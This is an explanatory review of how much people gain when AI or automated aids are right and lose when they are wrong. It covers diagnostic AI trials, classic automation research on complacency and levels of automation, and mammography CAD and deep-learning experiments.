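# Routine gains and error-induced losses when people work with capable AI assistants

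## How gains and losses from an AI assistant are measured

An AI assistant is a program that offers a person an answer, a diagnosis, a ranking or a draft, and leaves the final decision to that person. Doctors, recruiters, consultants and programmers now use such programs, and researchers have run experiments in all four professions to measure their effect. People usually do better with the assistant than alone when it is right. When it is wrong, many follow it anyway, and in several experiments they did worse than they would have without help. Much earlier research on cockpits and control rooms found a similar pattern, in which more automation improved normal performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. These findings raise the questions of whether the older trade-off predicts what happens with modern AI and whether the losses grow as the AI gets better. The answers depend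 on what counts as a gain and what counts as a loss.

A Swedish experiment found both a gain and a loss from supposed AI advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 primary-care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each eardrum was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without acute infection. The participants first diagnosed the photographs unaided, with thirty seconds for each. Immediately afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, with percentages that seemed to come from an AI system. There was no AI system, and one of the researchers had made up the percentages to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three. With the percentages, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs and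 fell from 41% to 25% on the other three.

### The four scores

| Photographs | Unaided | With the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 where the AI was right | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 3 where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% | 0% |
| All 21 | 64% | 75% | 86% |

The unaided baseline is how well the same kind of people do the same task without the assistant. A study also needs their assisted scores on cases where the assistant is right and on cases where it is wrong, plus the AI-alone score, which is what the assistant would get if people accepted its output every time. The two most important quantities are calculated from these scores. The routine gain, G, is the improvement over the unaided baseline on cases where the assistant is right, and the error-induced loss, L, is the fall below that baseline on cases where it is wrong. Here, both are 16 points.

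The baseline has to come from the same cases as the assisted scores. The three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the others, so a reader who saw only the assisted scores, 83% and 25%, might blame the whole 58-point gap on bad advice, when 26 of those points were there before anyone saw the advice. Hedman and colleagues note this difficulty and add that it made the errors harder to spot. Their estimate of L also rests on only three photographs, which is weak evidence.

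Comparing assisted people with the AI alone measures something different from comparing them with their own baseline. People who fall short of the AI have missed an opportunity, but that shortfall is not an error-induced loss. The Swedish participants did better than their own baseline and still finished 11 points behind the invented AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a large language model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who had only conventional resources.

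Some experiments have no unaided group, so they cannot show whether anyone did worse than they would have done unaided. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered advice and scored 84.9%. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. If the two halves did equally well on the three sound cases, the second half must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones. If such physicians would score 55% on those cases without ChatGPT, even the flawed advice helped them, but if they would score 75%, it lowered their scores by 13 points. The trial measured the difference between scores with good and bad advice, which is the gain from good advice (G) plus the loss from bad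 advice (L), and its data cannot separate the two.

### Net effect and break-even accuracy

Suppose the assistant is right on a share r of cases. The person gains G on those and loses L on the rest, so the net effect of having the assistant is

rG − (1 − r)L.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy, the share of cases the assistant must get right for gains and losses to cancel out:

L / (G + L).

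In a hypothetical example, a person scores 70% unaided, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The gain from right advice (G) is 20 points, the loss from wrong advice (L) is 30 points, and the break-even accuracy is 30/(20 + 30), or 60%.

| AI right on | With the assistant | Net effect | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 65% | −5 points | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 0 | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | +10 points | 80% |
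| 95% | 87.5% | +17.5 points | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies to the Swedish figures. G and L are both 16, so the break-even accuracy is 50%, and an assistant that is right on 86% of cases should add about 11 points, which matches the rise from 64% to 75%.

It may look odd that the person in the example breaks even with an assistant that is worse than the person alone. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains why. Let p be the person's unaided accuracy. Let h be the share of the person's own mistakes on which they take the AI's right advice, and f the share of their own correct answers that they give up for the AI's wrong advice. Assuming that the person and the AI err independently, the assisted score is

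pr + p(1 − r)(1 − f) + (1 − p)rh.

Setting r to 1 and then to 0 gives G = (1 − p)h and L = pf. In the invented example, h is two thirds and f is three sevenths, so the person takes good advice more readily than bad. If they took both at the same rate, the break-even accuracy would equal p, their own accuracy of 70%. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore gains only from an AI that is more accurate than they are. The better they can tell the two apart, the lower the break-even accuracy.

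Under these formulas, L can never exceed the unaided baseline on the cases where the AI is wrong, and G can never exceed the gap between the unaided baseline and a perfect score on the cases where the AI is right. Skilled people have higher baselines, so they can lose more and gain less.

The independence assumption is a strong one because people and machines often get the same hard cases wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who shares information with the AI but treats its advice as new evidence. Any AI helps if the overlap in information is small, but with a large overlap the person does worse than they would alone unless the AI's capability exceeds a threshold, which rises with the overlap.

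Losses can also come from the time it takes to weigh advice. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. After considering the advice, the person accepts it in half of cases and otherwise solves the problem in the remaining time, with 40% accuracy. The overall accuracy is 55% (half of 70% plus half of 40%), which is lower than that of the person or the aid alone.

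The arithmetic above treats G and L as fixed, but they may not be. A person whose assistant is nearly always right has less reason to check it, and if they check less, f rises and so does L. Suppose the AI in the invented example improves from 80% to 85% accuracy. If L stays at 30 points, the net effect grows from 10 points to 12.5. If the person checks less and L rises to 47 points, the net effect stays at about 10, and each remaining error does far more damage. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason L might rise: more capable systems produce more convincing output, so their mistakes are harder to detect. This is an argument rather than a measurement, so experiments are needed to determine whether L rises as assistants improve.

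### Planted errors

To measure L, an experimenter needs the assistant to be wrong often enough. A good assistant may err once in fifty cases, so a volunteer in an hour-long session might never see an error. Experimenters therefore plant errors at higher rates. The Pakistani trial put errors in three of six cases, as did a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. Real output can have an equally high error rate when someone has chosen the cases. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an AI's list of ten candidates missed the correct diagnosis in eight of 16 cases. The Swedish rate was lower, at three in 21.

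An average over all cases in such an experiment mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of r. In the invented example, the same person, behaving the same way, loses 5 points when half the advice is wrong and gains 17.5 when 5% of it is. A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* allows the same calculation with real clinicians, who saw six cases with AI predictions, three of them systematically biased. Their baseline accuracy was 73%, according to AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% when the clinicians saw standard predictions with explanations and fell by more than 11% with the biased ones. If both figures are read as percentage points, the AI lowers accuracy by about 3 points when half the predictions are biased and raises it by about 3 when one in ten is.

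G and L, reported separately, apply to other settings better than the average does, but they may also change between settings. Frequent errors in an experiment can make people more cautious, which would make L look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Experimenters can also make L larger by building trust in the system. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before the errors began.

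The alternative is to use the errors a real system makes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, some alone and the others with an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant alone was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. The assisted students caught most of its errors, but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. The drawback of this method is that an accurate system makes few errors to study. An assistant that is 98% accurate over 204 reviews makes about four, too few to estimate L well.

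### Words for reliance

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviors, while trust is an attitude, so a person may distrust a system and still use it to save time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequately checking other evidence. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, such as an alarm that fails to sound.

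Overreliance is easy to confuse with error-induced loss, but in the Swedish study the overreliance count was much larger than the loss. The 259 participants made 777 assisted judgments on the three photographs with wrong advice, and 585 of those were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes three ways of scoring, and the traditional one counts all 585 as overreliance. But in 411 of them the participant had already been wrong without the AI. Only 174 were correct answers that became wrong, and 44 wrong answers became correct. The net loss was 130 correct answers in 777, which lowered accuracy from 41% to 25%.

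*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found overreliance without a measurable loss in accuracy. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had little confidence. Where the model's own answer was right, accuracy rose from 43.5% unaided to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, participants still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time, but their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Their unaided accuracy on these questions was already so low that bad advice could not reduce it much.

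Other common measures track how often people go along with the AI. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Neither measure determines how accurate the final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time, a person who follows it two thirds of the time can score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which third of its answers they reject.

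*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two newer ratios that use only cases where either the person or the AI was right and the other was wrong. Relative AI reliance (h in the accounting above) is the share of their own mistakes that people correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (1 − f) is the share of their own correct answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. For the Swedish participants, relative self-reliance was 46% (148 of 322). Both ratios require an answer from before the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected. This answer gives each participant a baseline, but people who have already committed to an answer may weigh advice differently from people who see the advice at once.

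The choice of measure can change the finding. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, because that group scored 0.9 on an index in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. But the group's accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, from 56% to 36%, the largest drop of any group.

### Accuracy, speed and judged quality

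An assistant can change more than accuracy. Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds on each requirement. On one requirement, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91% but time fell by 24%, a gain that a study measuring only accuracy would have missed. The time available also affects the baseline. The students had ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend about four, and unaided reviewers in more of a hurry might well make more mistakes.

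When a task has no single right answer, experimenters have judges score the work. In the Pakistani trial, three physicians who did not know which group had written what scored each participant's reasoning against a rubric. The planted errors lowered that score by 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The same errors led to an 18.3-point drop in the share of cases in which the participant's top diagnosis was correct.

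The scheme is even harder to apply to conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer may be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, that a user may keep the argument and drop the recommendation, and that advice on a career or a relationship has no answer key. The share of cases in which the AI was right, r, therefore has no clear value, and the break-even formula can't be used. They propose judging by outcomes instead, such as whether the user reached the goal, measured days or weeks later if necessary.

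## The trade-off found in automation research, 1983 to 2014

Long before doctors had AI assistants, designers of automated power stations, chemical plants and aircraft had to worry about what people would do when the automation failed. In the classic statement of this worry, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to leave people the hardest part of a job while weakening their ability to do it.

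Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove people from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

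Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Takeover is also a bad time to be a beginner, because something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Knowledge fades too, since people easily recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out the plant's current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to do this, but a person who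 has to step in during an emergency must act without that preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult, though it looks easier than taking over from one. Vigilance experiments had found that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, who then cannot check its decisions one by one and can judge only whether they look acceptable. An operator whose judgment was not good enough to make the decisions seems unlikely to know when to overrule them.

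Bainbridge wrote mostly about machines that act, but she also considered machines that advise. She wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She cited a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the aid added to their work. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This bears on whether losses grow as machines improve. She had evidence for parts of her argument, such as the limits of vigilance, but she did not test whether people catch fewer failures when the automation is more dependable.

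### Reliability and the failures people miss

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions.

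Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. Usually an automated routine caught the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key. Participants knew that the routine was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching the malfunctions it missed. The routine caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in a block. This number stayed the same throughout for some participants and alternated from block to block for the others.

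The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, participants with changing reliability were catching more than 80% of the routine's misses. Those with constant reliability continued to catch few, although both groups had caught similarly high shares of malfunctions when monitoring by hand in practice. Their loss was therefore an error-induced loss in the strict sense. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never reached the other group's level.

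Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, when monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants caught the routine's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment was therefore partly a decision about where to direct attention. People with two other tasks stopped watching the gauges because the routine seemed to be handling them. Second, one result doesn't fit Bainbridge's last irony. Among participants whose routine had constant reliability, those whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse at spotting its misses than those whose routine caught 56%. However, with 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which is far too unreliable for a real cockpit.

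Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Their participants also flew by hand while watching simulated aircraft displays for failures, and they had to catch a single failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and so did experience with the system and more demanding displays. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. Because each participant had only one failure to catch, the design is better for showing that people miss rare failures than for estimating how often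 they do.

According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 paper on compliance with automation, research on diagnostic aids has found that people depend on an aid more as its reliability rises, but less than the higher reliability warrants. People with a better aid can therefore accept more of its remaining errors and still reject good advice.

### How much of the task the machine does

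Reliability is separate from the degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine takes on. Researchers divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might flag an abnormal reading, a program might combine several readings into a diagnosis, another might recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump might deliver it. Early computer aids for mammography marked suspicious spots on the image, a task near the beginning of this sequence. The degree of automation rises when a machine covers a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

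The trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, based on a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

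Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied in performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks, measures how well the two orders agree by comparing the conditions in pairs. It equals +1 if performance rises with every step of automation and −1 if it falls with every step. For example, in an experiment with three aids, the most automated one might do significantly better than the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs then agree with the order of automation, which gives a tau of .82 after a correction for ties. The researchers then averaged the taus across experiments.

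| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Positive / about zero / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance on return to manual | 9 | −.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system and of the automation. A negative figure for workload is a benefit, because it means people found the work less demanding with more automation.

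The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result in this table. The loss on return to manual is statistically significant (p = .03), but it did not appear in four of the nine experiments, and most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Ranks also leave out the size of an effect, so a two-second delay and a ruined process count the same if both are significant. Performance after a failure can get worse with each added degree of automation without dropping below the level people would reach with no automation. The averages therefore show the direction of the trade-off but not the size of the routine gain or the error-induced loss, so they can't be used in the net-effect formula.

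The most quoted result concerns the step from analyzing information to choosing an action. Six of the experiments compared aids on either side of that step, and their results showed a correlation of +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a return to manual work. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine does some of the choosing, and advised designers to keep people involved in decisions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

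The −.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure return to manual work. The two taus, −.82 and −1, average to about −.9, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both experiments. One of them, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, does not fit the meta-analysis's conclusion well. In that experiment, students whose aid recommended actions did as well on their return to manual work as students whose aid only gave a diagnosis. The loss appeared only with an aid that also carried the actions out, one stage after the boundary that the meta-analysis had identified. The ranking method yields a tau of exactly −.82 for that pattern.

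In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the few experiments with professionals or realistic simulators offer little evidence of the trade-off. In their later study of a simulated nuclear control room, more automation did not make operators worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues reply that in that study a part of the plant failed while the automation kept working, and that nobody measured routine performance. The question therefore remains open, although Jamieson and Skraaning maintain their sceptical position in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

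### Automation that stops and automation that is wrong

The meta-analysis defined failure as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the machine's work by hand. AI assistants can fail that way, for example when a server goes down, but they typically fail by giving a wrong answer while still running. The meta-analysis did include experiments in which people followed wrong advice, but it counted their errors as poor situation awareness, along with missed alarms and the results of questionnaires about what operators knew. So the −.34 does not include errors from following wrong advice, and the −.29 combines them with other measures. The distinction between wrong and missing advice in the work of Wickens, Clegg and colleagues does not match these categories either, because an alarm that fails to sound is neither an obvious breakdown nor advice that someone can follow.

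Manzey and colleagues tested the same people on both a breakdown of an automated aid and wrong advice from it. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, the students had to identify the cause, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady in the meantime. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had an aid that offered a diagnosis. For one of these groups it also listed the actions to take, and for another it listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed. All groups worked by hand in the first 40-minute block and again in the fifth. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they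 should check it.

| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

On ordinary faults, students with an aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for students working by hand. On the one fault that the aids misdiagnosed, 13 of the 14 unaided students (93%) ordered the right repair, but 18 of the 42 aided students followed the bad advice, so at most 57% of them got it right. The aids raised accuracy by about 9 points when they were right and lowered it by at least 36 points when they were wrong, so an aid would have to be right about 80% of the time to break even. This estimate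 is rough because it rests on one fault and 14 unaided students, but it does compare aided and unaided students on the same fault. The loss occurred even though the students had passed a test on the system and knew the aid could err.

The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not detectably depend on how much of the task the aid automated, which goes against the lumberjack effect. The design may explain this, because all three aids gave the same finished diagnosis, so even the least automated one had already done the part of the task that contained the error.

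Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so failing to check was not the main cause either. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings did not fit. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who copy down numbers without noticing them. The finding weakens the case for any safeguard that only requires people to open the evidence.

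Two earlier experiments, both summarized by Manzey and colleagues, did find that wrong advice was more harmful when the degree of automation was higher. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for handling ice on the aircraft, which requires a different response depending on whether it forms on the wings or the tail. One version reported where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with no aid, both versions led to more correct decisions when they were accurate and left pilots worse off when they were not. The version with recommendations did more harm, partly because pilots followed it even when it conflicted with what they could feel in the aircraft. The participants were commercial pilots in a full simulator, so the objection that the evidence comes from students doing simple tasks does not apply. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same in a command-and-control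 task. All their aids helped when right, but when the aids were wrong, people were less accurate than those without an aid, especially if the aid named a single best decision.

The size of the loss also depends on people's past experience with the aid. In earlier experiments with the same life-support simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to rely on it without checking. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, varied how long people worked with a reliable aid and whether it had already failed them once. They concluded that one failure changes people's behavior more than a series of correct recommendations does. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Letting people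 see failures in training avoids that problem, because the aid can remain reliable afterward.

There is less evidence on how people perform when they return to manual control, and the results are mixed. In the life-support experiment, the two groups that had still carried out the actions themselves improved between the first block and the last, as did people who had never had an aid. The group whose aid had done the work got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range. All three groups kept their ability to diagnose faults, even though an aid had done this for them for two hours. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that people took longer to make decisions after they lost an automated decision aid. But Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found better manual performance after people had worked with the most automated aid, apparently because those people had spent more time checking it. In another experiment,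 described in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, one of three flight tasks switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and the return to manual control caused no lasting loss.

### Four predictions for AI assistants

If AI assistants behave like the earlier machines, experiments with them should bear out four predictions. The support for each of them differs.

1. The more the AI does, the larger the gain when it is right and the worse the failure when it is wrong. A tool that writes the whole report should beat one that highlights relevant passages on the cases it handles well, and cost more on the others. The gain half of this is well established for automation. The failure half rests on fewer experiments, and the simulated life-support system, where all three aids did equal harm, contradicts it.

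2. The more reliable the AI, the smaller the share of its errors that people catch. The direct evidence comes from people watching instruments while busy with something else, and a doctor who weighs one recommendation at a time may pay more attention than they did.

3. Wrong recommendations harm people more than wrong information does. The pilots and the command-and-control participants support this, and the life-support students do not. A finished diagnosis looks like information but leaves little for the person to decide, so for an AI assistant the line may fall at any answer that a person could accept as it stands.

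4. People do worse unaided after someone takes the AI away. The automation experiments lasted hours, and they found losses mainly in work that the machine had carried out itself, with little or none in work that people had continued to practice. Bainbridge's warning was about years, and about operators who had never learned to do the job by hand.

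## Radiologists shown right and wrong computer readings, 2004 to 2026

Screening mammography provides an early test of these predictions on professionals, because radiologists used computer aids there well before deep learning. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on areas that might be cancer. Its makers intended the prompts to draw attention to those areas, leaving a radiologist or another trained reader to interpret them and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The automation researchers' reasoning implies that an aid that does so little of the task should do little harm when it fails.

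### Cancers the software left unmarked

A British trial of one such product, R2 ImageChecker, had 50 readers judge 180 sets of mammograms with and without prompts, at least a week apart. The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reanalysed the data in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* and found that readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the two readings. With the software, readers made better decisions about healthy women whose mammograms had left them unsure, apparently because the absence of a prompt reassured them. A further analysis, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, found that the software had both positive and negative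 effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

Alberdi and colleagues studied the danger of software reassuring readers when a woman has cancer. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cancers so that the software had missed 20. It had placed no prompt on some of these and had marked only the wrong areas on others. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to detect, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software, and they recalled 68%. Experienced readers who looked again knowing where the tumors were thought six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, and the table leaves those six out.

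| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt anywhere | 33% | 54% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 55% | 67% |
| All 24 visible cancers | 61% | 73% |

The loss on unmarked cancers was therefore 21 points. But the two groups contained different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers without software also recalled slightly more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was significant, but both suggest that this group was more inclined to recall women in general, which would exaggerate the loss. *The message matters* cites several later laboratory experiments that support the original finding. In these, correct prompts reduced misses, while failed prompts led to more misses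 than having no software.

Readers used to ignoring the software's many prompts may have taken an unmarked mammogram as a strong sign of health. The software placed about two prompts per case on average and left only 27% of the healthy women's mammograms in the new set unmarked. Trusting an unmarked image was fairly sensible in the earlier trial, where the software missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and the researchers did not tell the readers. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterward. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

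Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers stopped searching early or saw the abnormality and dismissed it. If they dismissed it, they were using a detection aid for diagnosis and treating an unmarked image as a recommendation not to recall the patient, which the software was not designed to give. That would blur the distinction between information and recommendation that the automation researchers' advice to designers relied on.

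Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* describes a 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of more than 429,000 mammograms. After clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CAD), specificity fell and the number of biopsies rose by 20%, with many of them following false alarms. According to Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists mostly rejected the study's design and conclusions, although prominent ones agreed that misuse of the software was a concern. The before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the clinics. Still, false alarms from CAD were very common. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports at least one prompt on 64% of cases, and readers were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms carried larger prompts. The prompts do not account for all of this difference,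 because tissue that the software marks often looks suspicious to a person too.

### Experiments with deep learning

Deep learning revived computer reading, and new experiments followed. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast imaging, and higher categories mean more suspicion of cancer. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

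| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they combine the gains from correct advice with the losses from wrong advice, because the experiment, like the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT, had no unaided arm. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the study's internal validity as strong because each reader serves as their own comparison. But the images with wrong advice may also have been harder than the others, as they were in the Swedish eardrum study.

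The comparison between levels of experience is more informative, since all three groups judged the same images. Their accuracy was almost equal when the AI was right but differed by up to 26 points when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at those 12 images anyway, but they also deferred less to the AI. When it suggested too high a category, they scored 1.2 on the researchers' measure of bias toward its suggestion, compared with 4.0 for inexperienced readers.

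In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session, without AI, provided a baseline. In the others, the researchers supplied "normal" or "abnormal" results from a pretend AI, which were wrong for 12 patients, four with cancer and eight without. They left out one radiologist, who had seen through the cover story.

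| Session | Missed cancers (AI result "normal") | Needless CT scans (AI result "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterward | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of error caused a true error-induced loss: about 18 to 30 percentage points for the missed cancers and 29 to 35 for the needless scans. These estimates are imprecise because five radiologists reading four cancers made only 20 judgments per session. The 95% interval for the unaided miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16%.

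The experiment also tested two remedies. Radiologists ordered fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to worries about liability, because a recorded disagreement with the AI looks bad if the AI turns out to be right. Boxes around suspicious areas reduced the number of cancers radiologists missed, even though cancers the AI missed got no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

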